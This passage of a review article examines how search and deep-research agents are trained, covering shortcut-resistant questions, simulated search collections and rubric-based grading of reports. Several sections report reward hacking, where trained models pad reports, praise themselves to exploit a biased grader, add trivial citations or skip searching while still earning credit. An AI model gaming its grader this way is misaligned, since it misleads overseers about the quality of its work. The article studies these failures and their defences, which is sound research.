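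The scores on the two BrowseComp tests also depend on context management, which keeps a long search from exceeding the amount of text the model can read. In an earlier version of FORT-Searcher, the software cleared the history and restarted from the original question if the agent had not answered within 300 turns. Restarting is useful after a failed search, but the agent didn't learn to do it from the training questions.

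Training raised BrowseComp scores by 5.3 to 18.9 points without context management, depending on the model, and by 17.8 to 21.2 points with it, as the table shows. So for at least one of the three models, 12 points or more of the improvement appeared only when the software managed the context. On BrowseComp-ZH, training added 16.4 to 25.8 points even without context management.

Even the part that comes from training depends heavily on the teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scores 84.4% on BrowseComp. The largest FORT-Searcher scores within about a point of that. A student would presumably learn much from this teacher whatever questions the developers chose. The comparison of four sets of 3,000 trajectories therefore better shows what FORT's questions contribute, although their benefit might be larger with more data.

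Comparisons between projects are hard to interpret for the same reason. With the same base model, an agent trained on FORT scored 77.2% on BrowseComp and REDSearcher scored 57.4%, but their developers used different training procedures and probably different amounts of data. An earlier FORT-Searcher with that base model scored 72.2%, so two versions of one project can differ by more than the 3.2 points in the controlled comparison.

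Du and colleagues trained an agent on OpenSeeker's questions and reached 29.5% on BrowseComp, compared with the 15.3% they list for DeepDive, even though DeepDive's questions expose the answer later. They attribute part of this result to the trajectories. The teacher worked from summaries of earlier search results that left out distracting text, while the student learned from the full results. So good trajectories may compensate for questions with shortcuts, at least on this benchmark.

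### A case for shorter trajectories

*PrimeSeeker* challenges the idea that good training data must contain long searches. Peng and colleagues design each question around a basic skill. The agent must identify an unnamed thing from two or three facts on different pages, then use its name to look up the next thing. The resulting 9,221 trajectories average only 19.5 tool calls and contain almost no repeated queries. A 30-billion-parameter agent fine-tuned on them and on 902 Chinese trajectories from OpenSeeker scored 34.3% on 200 BrowseComp questions.

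This is higher than OpenSeeker's 29.5%, but a sample of 200 questions has a sampling error of about three points. *OpenSeeker-v2* reports 46.0% with trajectories that average 64.7 steps, and attributes the improvement to harder questions. Peng and colleagues also helped their teacher model by highlighting relevant passages in its search results, which partly explains the low number of calls. They did not measure when the answer first appeared, so a short trajectory in their data might be either an efficient search or a shortcut.

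They also argue that their agent, after further training by reinforcement learning, searches more efficiently than others. They compared three agents on the two editions of xbench-DeepSearch, allowing each up to 300 tool calls per question. On the later edition, their agent solved 68% of the questions with an average of 68.6 calls, while MiroThinker, an agent trained for long searches, solved 58% with an average of 144.2.

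But the agents could retry up to five times, and the test stopped as soon as an answer matched the key. A real user has no key to check against. An agent that guesses quickly gets more tries out of the same budget, so this test can reward the quick guessing that shortcut-resistant questions are supposed to discourage. In a single attempt, MiroThinker's published accuracy was 57.2%, and the PrimeSeeker agent's was 41.0%.

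### Higher scores or better habits

None of these scores measures whether the trained agents take fewer shortcuts. Deng and colleagues measured hit times and answer-before-evidence rates on the training questions but report neither for the agents they trained. An agent can score higher because it searches more thoroughly, or because it makes better guesses and checks them.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the gains come from more thorough searching. A base model should know roughly the same facts before and after training, so new knowledge is unlikely to explain them. When agents were compared under limits on the number of calls, FORT-Searcher did best at medium and high limits, where an agent that had learned to search patiently should have an advantage. But a higher limit also lets an agent try more guesses.

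Other projects have measured the behaviour of trained agents, mostly by counting searches. In *SearchArt*, the average number of tool calls dropped sharply early in reinforcement learning and then levelled off, while the reward kept rising. *SearchArt* interprets this as a sign of more efficient searching, but an agent that had learned to guess earlier would produce the same trends.

The rate of repeated searches is a little more informative, because a repeated query rarely finds anything new. *Boosting Deepresearch and LongContext Ability with Self-Generated Deepresearch Rollouts Traces* (2026) reports that extra training on long texts reduced near-duplicate searches on BrowseComp from 23.7% to 18.1% in a 9-billion-parameter agent. The agent also opened nearly twice as many pages. Training can therefore change search habits, but the experiment changed the type of training task, not the number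 of shortcuts in the questions.

The closest measurements come from *Chaining the Evidence* and *PhantomEnvironments*, which looked at how many clues an agent documented and how it phrased its first query. The agents trained on the two 100-call sets would allow a more direct test. Running both on BrowseComp-Plus would show which one names answers before finding evidence, and which one checks the remaining clues after it has a candidate. Running them on LiveBrowseComp would show whether the 3.2-point advantage persists when neither agent can remember the answers.

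## How the search environment changes what agents learn

Deng and colleagues used the same search tool throughout each comparison, so their results show the effect of the questions but not of the tool. The tool can have a large effect. On BrowseComp-Plus, where the questions and documents are fixed, a better search engine more than doubled GPT-4.1's score.

The earlier question was about a violinist from a village whose ferry sank in the 1930s. Suppose the only news report says that a passenger boat went down in 1934. If the retriever, the part of a search tool that selects documents for a query, matches meanings, it could find this report from the query "village ferry sank 1930s". A retriever that matches words would probably miss it, and the agent would have to try other wordings. A tool that shows long excerpts from ten pages may also save the agent a search, because one excerpt may already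 name the village school and the music teacher.

The same retriever may make some questions easy and others hard. *Q2D-Web* (Bykov, 2026) tested 13 retrievers on 190 million web documents, using 70,000 queries that agents had written in ten languages. The ranking of the retrievers differed substantially between topics, languages and types of query.

A retriever can also introduce its own memory shortcut. Dense retrievers, which turn queries and passages into lists of numbers and compare them, are built from language models that learned facts in training. Goldberg (2026) studied eight of them in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* and found that they favour passages naming an answer that is likely given what they learned, even when the passage states the wrong relation. A vague query may therefore bring up the answer because of facts the retriever learned in training. The answer-before-evidence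 indicator would not detect this, since the answer first appears in retrieved text.

### Live, fixed and purpose-built collections

The live web is the most realistic place to train, but searching it is expensive and slow. *SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one pass over 30,000 questions, with eight attempts per question and three searches per attempt, takes 720,000 searches and costs more than $500. Current agents search far more. *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, a December 2026 announcement from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), puts a single training run at roughly 10 million queries. At 300 requests per second, the limit Ai2 assumes for a commercial search service, those queries would take more than nine hours, no matter how many processors the developer had.

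Live search results also change from day to day, and searches sometimes fail. If an attempt fails because of an error in the search service, training penalizes the agent's decisions even though they didn't cause the failure.

A fixed copy of Wikipedia avoids these problems, but Zhao and colleagues found that it may not match the questions. Zhang, He and colleagues argue that such mismatches make training unstable, because an agent can lose reward despite reasoning correctly, or earn it for an invented answer that happens to agree with the answer key.

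The other option is to produce the questions and the collection together, from real pages or from invented ones.

| Environment | Search fees | Repeatable | Leaked answers | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live web | High | No | Agents may find copies of the dataset | Full |
| Copy of Wikipedia | None | Yes | No dataset copies, but models have read the articles | Real pages of one kind |
| Pages collected for the questions | Low, paid once | Yes | Only if the developer collects them by accident | Real pages, but far fewer |
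| Invented world | None | Yes, if the pages are fixed | None | Pages written by a model |

### How DR-Anything builds a collection

Chen, Faria and colleagues, in *DR Tulu 2*, describe DR-Anything, a method for building a collection of real pages around training questions. It has four steps:

1. The developer supplies a set of documents and as few as 100 seeds, such as names, facts or users' queries.
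2. A research agent explores the documents from each seed and gathers information that the agent in training won't see.
3. It uses this information to write a question and a way to grade the answers.
4. The software simulates the queries that another agent would probably make when attempting the question, runs them once on the live web, and adds the pages to the local collection.

The last step does the most to prevent shortcuts. If the collection held only the pages behind the questions, almost any search would return useful evidence. The simulated queries should also bring in pages about other violinists and other sunken ferries, which an agent on the live web would have to read and reject. BrowseComp-Plus collected its distractors in a similar way.

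Chen, Faria and colleagues kept the training questions the same and changed the collection to test whether the extra pages help. Agents trained with the expanded collection did better than those trained with a fixed local one such as Wikipedia.

Because searches run locally, the developers could also allow attempts of up to 150 tool calls and 128,000 tokens. Ai2 notes that some earlier open agents trained with as few as 10 tool calls per attempt. An agent limited to 10 calls can't learn to complete a search that needs 50.

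### Simulated and live training compared

The developers built three environments for general web search, financial filings and scientific literature. They trained agents either in these environments or on the live web, then compared how the agents performed on the live web.

| Training | Live-web accuracy (%) | Search fees | Average wait for searches, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | – | – |
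| Live web | 35.4 | $4,548 | 186 seconds |
| Simulation | 38.2 | $17.52 | 0.8 seconds |

The fees don't include the computing cost of the agent that explores the documents and writes the questions. But live training needs questions too, so this omission barely changes the comparison.

The evidence that training with simulated search does not reduce accuracy is stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy. The 2.8-point difference could be partly chance, and Chen, Faria and colleagues say only that agents trained with simulated search matched those trained with live search.

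*DR Tulu 2* cites earlier work by Wan and colleagues (2026), which reported that agents trained with local search do worse. It adds that agents trained on ready-made collections often do worse than those trained with live search. These findings are compatible with the new one if the gap comes from an unsuitable collection. The comparison with Wikipedia suggests that it does, because changing only the collection changed the result.

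The size of any gap also depends on where the agents are tested. The *SearchGym* results include two versions of ASearcher, a 7-billion-parameter agent. The version trained on local documents averaged 56.6% on seven question-answering datasets, compared with 54.6% for the version trained on the web. But both searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia during the test, which suits the locally trained agent. To show that local training is good enough for real use, developers have to test on the live web, as Ai2 did.

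### Why a weaker retriever may train a better agent

Chen, Faria and colleagues also found that agents trained with a weaker retriever searched more persistently and scored higher on the live web than agents trained with a stronger dense retriever. They call this result surprising, since a stronger retriever gives the agent better evidence to learn from.

One possible explanation is that easy retrieval rewards agents for stopping early. Suppose a question requires finding four pages in a fixed order, and each query has the same chance of finding the next page, regardless of earlier results. The table shows how often an agent reaches the fourth page if it gives up after one, three or six failed queries for any one page.

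| Chance that a query works | Gives up after one | After three | After six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 99.6% | Nearly 100% |
| 50% | 6% | 59% | 94% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% |

With the strongest retriever, an agent that never retries still succeeds two-thirds of the time, and allowing a fourth try adds almost nothing. If that agent moves to a search engine where half of its queries fail, and it gives up after one failure, it will reach the fourth page in only 6% of attempts. An agent trained with the middle retriever has had to learn to reword its queries and keep searching.

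The last row suggests that a retriever can be too weak, because an agent learns nothing from a question on which every attempt fails. *ZeroSearch*, an earlier method, deals with this by making searches harder over time. It replaces the search engine with a language model and gradually lowers the quality of the documents that the model writes (*A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, 2025).

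But the agents' greater persistence and higher scores don't prove this explanation. A weaker retriever also makes questions harder, so fewer of them are too easy to teach the agent anything. If this is the cause, harder questions with a strong retriever would work just as well. The weaker retriever's errors may also resemble those of the live search engine. Or the stronger retriever may have found answers through the bias that Goldberg describes, so the agent had less to do.

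A developer could separate the first two explanations by giving each retriever its own set of questions, chosen so that the untrained agent succeeds equally often with both. If the agent trained with the weaker retriever still searched more persistently, overall difficulty couldn't be the reason. The developer could test persistence more directly by giving both agents a tool that returns nothing useful for the first three queries, then counting how often each rewords its query and how often it answers anyway.

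More persistence isn't always better, since the agents that Liu and colleagues studied often kept searching when it didn't help. In Ai2's comparison, though, accuracy rose with persistence, so at least some of the extra searching was probably useful.

### Training in an invented world

SearchGym uses no real facts. Zhang, He and colleagues generate a network of fictional people, organisations and other entities, and a language model writes a Wikipedia-style page for each, giving about 3,600 pages. For every link between two entities, they generate 15 search queries and keep the link only if at least five find the right page. They turn paths through the remaining network into more than 41,000 questions with 1 to 12 links. The agent first practises on single chains of up to six links, then on longer questions and ones that combine several chains.

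An agent can't remember facts about fictional people, so it has to search for them. After training on questions about such people, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.6% on the seven real question-answering datasets, four points above the web-trained ASearcher. Nearly all of that lead came from multi-hop questions, where the model scored 4 to 10 points higher than ASearcher on each dataset. On the three single-fact datasets, the two agents were within 1.5 points of each other.

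The benefit varied greatly with the starting model. The 58.6% comes from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, while the version already trained to follow instructions reached only 46.5% in the same environment. Zhang, He and colleagues report the best saved version (checkpoint) from each training run, which may make the scores slightly higher than those of a typical run.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) goes further by having a language model invent the world and write search results as the agent works. Agents trained entirely in these fictional worlds also improved significantly on real search tasks. So agents can learn useful search skills without real facts, although neither result shows that invented pages teach those skills better than real ones.

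SearchGym's rule for keeping links removes facts that are too hard to find, but it allows links for which only a third of the queries work. If an agent's own queries did no better, it would need three tries on average to find such a page. The rule therefore conflicts less with the finding about weaker retrievers than it seems to. It keeps the evidence findable without making every search easy, which may be what a training environment needs.

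### Shortcuts that a closed collection removes and adds

An agent searching a closed collection of pages can't find a copy of the dataset on another site, unless the developer included one. New web pages can't make the questions easier either. The developer can also look for pages that support several clues and remove them, which is impossible on the live web.

A small document collection can let an agent earn rewards by guessing. Suppose a question gives five clues about a violinist, and the collection contains a dozen violinists, only one of whom attended a village school and won a national prize. On the web, many violinists may fit those two clues, so the agent needs the other three. In the collection, it can stop after two and still earn the full reward, so it may learn to accept the first candidate that fits a few clues. The developer wouldn't notice the problem by checking the question's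 clues against the web.

Adding random pages would do little to prevent this, because a new page helps only if it could be mistaken for one that contains the right answer. When Bykov reduced the web collection to a third of its size, the share of relevant documents among a retriever's first 1,000 results rose by only 3 to 7 percentage points. The reduced collection kept the documents that retrievers ranked highest, including those most easily mistaken for relevant ones. DR-Anything's simulated queries should have a similar effect, since they collect pages that an agent is likely to encounter.

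The simulated queries may also limit which search strategies succeed. If an agent writes a good query that the software didn't predict, the page it needs may be missing, even though it is on the live web. The agent then gets no reward for an approach that would have worked there. Over many questions, this could train it to search like the model that predicted the queries. Using several different models to predict queries would reduce the risk.

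In SearchGym, the page about an entity describes both its attributes and its links to other entities. An agent can therefore search for a name, open the page and read the next name, without learning how to find a fact that appears only on another entity's page. The agent can also confirm several clues from a single page, which is a weakness of InfoSeek too.

SearchGym's pages also all come from one set of facts, so they don't contradict each other unless the model makes a mistake when writing them. The agent can therefore earn its reward without learning to question a source. Tests on ordinary question-answering datasets might not reveal this. *DeepStress* (2026) provides a way to check. It intercepts an agent's searches and returns synthetic documents whose trustworthiness, relevance and factual accuracy the experimenter controls. The experimenter could give the same false document to an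 agent trained on consistent pages and to one trained on the live web, and see which looks for a second source.

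## Making open-ended research tasks that can be graded

Two good reports on whether cities should charge drivers to enter the centre may draw on different cities and reach different conclusions. Methods for short-answer questions therefore don't apply directly to open-ended tasks. FORT, for example, lengthens the route to one correct answer. A report has no such answer, so a developer can't work out the shortest route to it, record when it first appears, or use string matching to compute the reward. Instead, a grader, usually another model, scores the report against a rubric, and training reinforces whatever raises the score. Better research may raise it, but changing the writing is often easier.

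### Shortcuts that raise a rubric score

An agent can pad a report to touch on every point the rubric might list, or mention a point without establishing it. It can also add citations to statements that hardly need them, or use phrases that the grader tends to score highly.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often a model gets credit for points it hasn't established. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini deciding which criteria each response met. Although the model was not a search agent, its reward worked in the same way. Every 25 steps, three stronger models checked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited. The share that all three rejected, weighted by importance, rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With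 a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%.

The experiment produced 53,447 cases in which a grader gave credit for a criterion the response had not fully met. In 36% of them, the response met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the response had left unstated or unsupported. In the rest, the grader accepted a related claim or a response that was merely on the right topic. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many errors, with nearly the same proportion of each type.

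A stronger grader didn't prevent padding. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's responses, but judges without it preferred the untrained model's. Training had made the responses more complete but less accurate and less concise. The rubrics mostly rewarded responses for including things and didn't penalise other faults. The judges without a rubric were also models, so their preference doesn't prove that the trained model's responses were worse. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with its own rubrics, the model trained with the stronger grader kept improving.

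In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a grader a known bias to study wording aimed at the grader. In one experiment, a response earned a bonus of 0.5 if it praised itself. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with this bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus. Because the bias was artificial, the result shows how much damage such a bias can do, not how common such biases are. The model did not exploit the bias in two of the eight combinations of bias and dataset, perhaps because it seldom produced the favoured wording by chance.

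Citation scores have a similar weakness if they average over all citations. Suppose a report makes four important claims and its sources support two of them, so half its citations pass. Adding 16 correct citations for trivial facts raises the share to 90% without improving the support for the important claims. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes another trick, copying retrieved text word for word so that the citations match it.

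An agent may also skip the search. Piao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* that several trained research agents scored higher on HealthBench without tools than with them. If a rubric covers only a report's content, a remembered fact gets the same score as one the agent looked up.

### How QUEST writes a task

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, generate research tasks from requirements that software can check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes each task in six steps:

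1. It starts from trending Google searches and thinks of related keywords.
2. It searches the web and reads the pages it finds.
3. It extracts constraints that can be checked, such as numerical limits and required properties.
4. It arranges the constraints in a rubric tree.
5. It writes a question that states every constraint in the tree.
6. It writes a sample answer with sources, to show that the task is possible.

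The rubric tree must not require a particular entity when several would be valid. If a task needs a major concert arena in New York City, the rubric can't require Madison Square Garden. This is nearly the opposite of FORT's approach, in which the clues must rule out all but one answer.

Each leaf of the tree is a yes-or-no check. If a critical check fails, the branch above it fails too, while other checks earn partial credit. Branches can be independent or sequential. In a sequence, one failure fails everything after it. GPT-5 turns the tree into a grading program. Filtering reduced 17,000 draft tasks to 5,934. People agreed with 108 of the programs' 110 verdicts, and in the other two the program had accepted a wrong answer.

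For full reports, QUEST uses rubrics with the same four headings (instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight). Claude writes specific criteria under each and sets their weights. The grader scores the report alongside a reference report. An earlier version scored reports on their own, but about half received nearly full marks.

The grader during reinforcement learning was a small model, Qwen3-4B. This is risky because Mahmoud and colleagues' model readily exploited GPT-4o-mini. Xie and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B's rankings with those of the larger GPT-OSS-20B on 45 tasks with three reports each, and the two models ranked the three reports in the same order on 28 of them. But agreement on existing reports doesn't show whether an agent could learn to exploit the small grader's mistakes.

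### A small rubric tree

Suppose the task is to find two cities that charge drivers to enter the centre and judge which charge cut traffic more. The rubric tree has three branches of equal weight, one for each city and one for the comparison.

Each city branch has a critical check, which requires a cited page confirming that the city has such a charge. If it passes, the branch's score is the share of two further checks that the report meets:

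- A cited source gives traffic levels before and after the charge.
- The report uses evidence to test another explanation for the change.

The comparison branch scores 1 if the report compares figures measured in the same way, and 0 otherwise.

A superficial report covers London and Stockholm. It confirms that both cities introduced charges, says that traffic fell in both, adds that other factors may have contributed, and concludes that London's charge was more effective. It gives before-and-after figures only for London. The London branch scores 0.5 and the other two score 0, so the overall score is 0.17.

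A well-supported report covers Stockholm and Milan, with comparable figures for both. It tests another explanation for Stockholm but doesn't mention one for Milan. Its branches score 1, 0.5 and 1, which average 0.83.

| Rubric | Superficial report | Well-supported report |
|---|---|---|
| Checks require evidence | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Checks require only a mention | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Checks require evidence, and the report must cover London | 0.17 | 0 |

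In the second version, a report passes if it says that traffic fell, mentions other possible causes and names a winner. The superficial report does all of this for both cities, while the better one loses half the credit for one branch because of its omission about Milan. The third version adds a critical check at the top of the tree that requires London to be one of the cities. The better report then fails completely because it covers two other valid cities. QUEST's rule about entities is meant to prevent this error.

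QUEST's reward also includes a citation check:

$$R = 0.75\,s + 0.25\,f s$$

Here $s$ is the rubric score and $f$ is the share of citations that support their claims, excluding any the checker can't decide. With the second rubric, the better report earns at most 0.83. The superficial one earns more than that if over a third of its citations support their claims, which is easy when the claims are so general. The citation check therefore does little to correct a rubric that rewards mere mentions.

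### Changing the rubric as the agent learns

DR Tulu revises its rubrics during training. Before training, the software searches the web for each question, and a model uses the results to write initial criteria, which remain in use throughout. At each training step, the model reads the agent's latest reports and search results. It then adds criteria for strengths the rubric doesn't cover and negative criteria for bad behavior, such as copying retrieved text.

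To limit grading costs, the software keeps only the added criteria whose scores vary most between reports. A criterion that four of eight reports meet can help train the agent, but the software drops any criterion that all or none of them meet. However, variation doesn't show that a criterion is important. A criterion about a formatting habit found in half the reports would rank above one about a serious factual error found in a single report.

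The changing rubric makes a shortcut harder to exploit for long, if the model that writes the criteria detects it. Removing the added criteria lowered average benchmark scores by up to two points, and the gap widened as training continued. This supports changing the rubric but doesn't show that the benefit came from stopping exploitation, because the new criteria also reward useful facts the agent has found. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training reward didn't necessarily bring better benchmark results.

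*RubricArmor* (2026) describes two other defences. Its own method repairs faulty rubrics before training, while an earlier method, Rubric Dropout, leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each step.

Developers can also stop training before exploitation does much harm. Mahmoud and colleagues show the trained model the rubric, have it write responses, and then measure the probability it assigns to those responses without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising almost to the end of training, so they did not indicate when to stop.

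### Building the question and rubric from the same evidence

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, collect the evidence before writing the question. A model starts with a broad topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers and repeatedly divides it into narrower questions, keeping only those that retrieved documents can answer. It then writes the research question and about seven grading criteria from the resulting evidence tree. Roughly 58% of the criteria are factual and have supporting documents, and the rest concern reasoning or comparison. A second model checks that the question asks for what the criteria reward, and it revised over 90% of the tasks.

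Specific factual criteria make it harder to earn credit with vague or false statements. To test this, Zhu and colleagues took 750 reports and changed three to five facts in each, such as names and dates. The original scored higher than the altered version in 93.9% of pairs with rubrics from evidence trees, and in 86.8% with rubrics that a model wrote from the question and search results. The test somewhat favours the evidence-tree rubrics, because the reports came from an agent trained to include the kind of facts those rubrics check. It also doesn't cover padding.

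The method also improved training. With the same questions and training procedure, evidence-tree rubrics gave an average benchmark score of 67.1, compared with 64.8 for rubrics written from the question alone and 63.3 for those written with search results. Shao and colleagues had found that search results helped, but only by about half a point on the three benchmarks that both projects used. Searching before writing a rubric may therefore achieve little unless the writer also works out what an answer needs to cover.

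DeepRubric's criteria don't change during training. An agent trained on 9,000 tasks stopped improving after about one pass through them, and further training sometimes lowered its scores, while one trained on 18,000 tasks kept improving. The first agent may have begun to exploit the fixed rubrics, but ordinary overfitting would produce the same pattern.

Factual criteria can also penalise a good report that uses different evidence. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a partial remedy. When a rubric comes from one article, the software searches for each required fact elsewhere, then revises or drops criteria that other sources don't fully support. This removes facts that an agent couldn't reasonably find, but the rubric can still require easily found facts that a good report doesn't need.

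### Learning criteria from people's choices

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses human judgements to train the model that writes the rubrics. Experts compared 5,651 pairs of reports, with three judging each pair. The model earns a reward when its rubric gives a higher score to the report that most of them preferred, and smaller rewards when the rubric is well made.

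On pairs held back from training, the learned rubrics agreed with the majority 65.7% of the time, compared with 60.8% for rubrics written by GPT-5 and 48.8%, no better than chance, for a general rubric written by people. Lv and colleagues treat 71.4%, the rate at which two experts agreed with each other, as a practical upper limit. But the rubrics are scored against the majority's choice, which is easier to predict than one expert's. The published vote counts imply that each expert agreed with the majority about 86% of the time, counting the expert's own vote, so there is more room for improvement than the paper suggests.

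Training with the learned rubrics also produced a better agent, which scored 49.3 on DeepResearch Bench, a test of report writing, compared with 43.4 for one trained with GPT-5's rubrics. The learned rubrics are harder to exploit because their criteria are linked to what readers prefer. But before the experts saw the reports, a filter removed those with obvious factual errors, disorganised citations or superficial collections of facts. The rubric-writing model therefore had few chances to learn criteria that catch these faults, which an agent in training may well produce. The model also stays fixed while the agent trains, so it can't adapt to new ways of exploiting its rubrics.

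### Training the writer and evaluator together

Piao and colleagues' HOTE system extends self-play to reports. A proposer writes research tasks, a solver writes reports, and a judge grades them. The judge is a fixed model, but it revises its rubrics after comparing the solver's reports and adds negative criteria, much as DR Tulu does. It also summarises the solver's common weaknesses, and the proposer uses the summary to write the next tasks.

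The proposer gets a higher reward when fewer reports meet the criteria based on those weaknesses, but a criterion counts only if at least one report meets it. This rule excludes impossible criteria but not those the judge applies erratically, because one mistaken pass among eight reports makes such a criterion look difficult but achievable.

Piao and colleagues report that the system needs all three parts to reach its best scores. This is evidence that the parts improve performance, not that they reduce exploitation. They also found that when the solver trained entirely without tools, its scores with tools on DeepResearch Bench rose and then fell, apparently because it had learned to rely too much on memory as a shortcut. They therefore give it tools for half the tasks in the later stage of training.

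In *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) train one model to both write reports and evaluate them. In their system, SCORE, the evaluator chooses what to assess and how much weight to give each aspect, and it can run its own searches to check the reports. A fixed program limits its choices and sets rules for checking evidence, so the evaluator can't make the test easy. According to the paper, report quality improved consistently.

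The evaluator's own reward is less reassuring because it depends on how closely several reports on the same question agree in their conclusions, not on whether those conclusions are right. Zhu and colleagues present agreement as a sign of a stable rubric rather than a test of correctness. If every report wrongly concludes that London's charge cut traffic more than Stockholm's, the evaluator still gets the full reward for agreement. The writer also sees the chosen criteria before it starts, so it can tailor the report to them. Because the writer and the evaluator are the same model, they are likely to share false beliefs, which only the evaluator's searches can correct.

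## Whether the training carries over to open-ended research

Short-answer questions are easier to grade than reports, and developers know more about removing shortcuts from them. If an agent trained on these questions also learned to write good reports, developers could avoid much of the trouble with rubrics. Shao and colleagues, who trained DR Tulu on reports, state in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research* that short-answer training "does not extend to realistic long-form tasks". But in *SearchSwarm*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on short-answer questions alone, and it came within 1.4 points of DR Tulu on four tests of long answers.

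### What would show that the skill carries over

A clean test would compare three copies of one model: one with no further training, one trained only on short-answer questions, and one trained on reports. All three would then write reports with the same tools and limits. If the copy trained on short answers beat the untrained one, some of its training carried over. Comparing it with the copy trained on reports would show how far short-answer training falls short of training on reports directly.

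Models have to be compared using the same tools because software can change a score as much as training does. Lan and colleagues list an average of 36.6 on the four tests for Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model. In the search software built for DR Tulu, the same model averages 31.9, according to the scores in Ai2's *DR Tulu 8B*. On DeepResearch Bench, one of the four tests, it scores 33.3 in one set-up and 18.2 in the other.

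Even with the same tools, a better report may come from better evidence or from better writing. Researchers could separate the two by swapping the parts. Each agent would gather sources, and each model would then write a report from its own sources and from the other's. Suppose the scores came out like this:

| | Untrained model writes | Trained model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent's sources | 50 | 60 |
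| Trained agent's sources | 54 | 64 |

Training raised the overall score from 50 to 64, but only four of those 14 points come from better sources and the other ten come from the writing. Lan and colleagues score only finished reports, so their results can't show whether the sources or the writing improved.

### How the tests grade a report

ScholarQA contains questions about scientific literature and grades both the content of an answer and whether its citations support it. ResearchQA takes its questions and criteria from survey articles in many academic fields, so it mostly rewards including the points a specialist would cover. HealthBench consists of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. Piao and colleagues found that several agents did better on HealthBench without search tools, which makes it a doubtful test of research.

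DeepResearch Bench has 100 tasks. A grading model scores each report, and a reference report, under the four headings that QUEST's rubrics also use. The result is

$$s=\frac{J_{\text{report}}}{J_{\text{report}}+J_{\text{reference}}}$$

where $J$ is the weighted score from the grader. Multiplied by 100, a score of 50 means that the report did as well as the reference. A score of 40 means that it earned about 67% of the reference's marks, and 45 means about 82%. Small differences on this test are therefore larger than they look.

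### Training on short answers alone

SearchSwarm's main agent can hand part of a task to a subagent, which is the same model starting with an empty context. The main agent writes a brief that explains the subtask, why it matters and what the search has already established. The subagent searches and returns a short report that must include a citation for every important conclusion.

Lan and colleagues took their training questions from REDSearcher and OpenSeeker, so every question had a single short answer. They recorded trajectories in this set-up and kept only those with correct final answers and no invented citations or repeated identical tool calls. They then fine-tuned Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search agent with 30 billion parameters, on these trajectories. The table compares the fine-tuned model with the original Tongyi DeepResearch and with DR Tulu.

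| Test | Tongyi DeepResearch | SearchSwarm | DR Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA | 46.5 | 79.2 | 88.3 |
| HealthBench | 46.2 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| ResearchQA | 66.7 | 80.2 | 75.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 40.6 | 44.4 | 45.4 |
| Average | 50.0 | 64.2 | 65.6 |

SearchSwarm improved on all four tests. On DeepResearch Bench, its score rose from roughly 68% of the reference's to 80%. These gains are hard to reconcile with the claim that short-answer training doesn't carry over to long answers at all.

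More than half of the total improvement comes from ScholarQA, though, and the average gain on the other three tests is 8.0 points. ScholarQA grades citations, and SearchSwarm's training required the main agent to write a full explanation with in-text citations, even for a question with a one-word answer. Lan and colleagues name this requirement as one likely reason for the improvement. An agent that has learned to cite its sources could gain many points on ScholarQA without searching any better.

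Their other explanation is that delegation taught the agent to divide a question into parts and follow several lines of inquiry at once. Delegation also lets the agent read more, since each subagent has its own 64,000-token context. Tongyi DeepResearch never used subagents, even when they were available.

On BrowseComp, a short-answer benchmark, SearchSwarm with subagents beat Tongyi DeepResearch by 24.7 points. When Lan and colleagues turned the subagents off and tested both agents on 200 of the questions, the lead was 8.5 points. On BrowseComp-ZH, it fell from 26.6 points to 6.8. So only a quarter to a third of the lead remained without subagents. If the same holds for reports, most of the 14-point gain depends on having subagents during the test. Lan and colleagues did not run the report tests with the subagents off, or with an agent whose training did not require citations.

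The starting model also complicates the comparison. Tongyi DeepResearch was already a search agent, so the experiment measures the effect of further short-answer training. Lan and colleagues also fine-tuned a general-purpose model on the same data. Testing that model on open-ended research would have been a cleaner comparison, but they report only its short-answer results.

The comparison with DR Tulu is weaker than the one with Tongyi DeepResearch. DR Tulu has 8 billion parameters, so the agents differ in size as well as in training. Its scores in the table are identical to those Ai2 published, so Lan and colleagues probably copied them. They ran SearchSwarm on only 200 questions from each of HealthBench and ResearchQA. If scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average of 200 has a standard error of about 1.8. The 1.4-point difference between the agents'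 overall averages therefore doesn't show which is better.

### Training on a mixture of tasks

Another comparison involving Tongyi DeepResearch is closer to a controlled one. Xie and colleagues applied their QUEST method, which trains on both checkable tasks and reports, to the model that Tongyi DeepResearch was built from. They describe Tongyi DeepResearch's training data as questions with single answers.

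| Test | Tongyi DeepResearch | QUEST-30B |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 43.4 | 37.0 |
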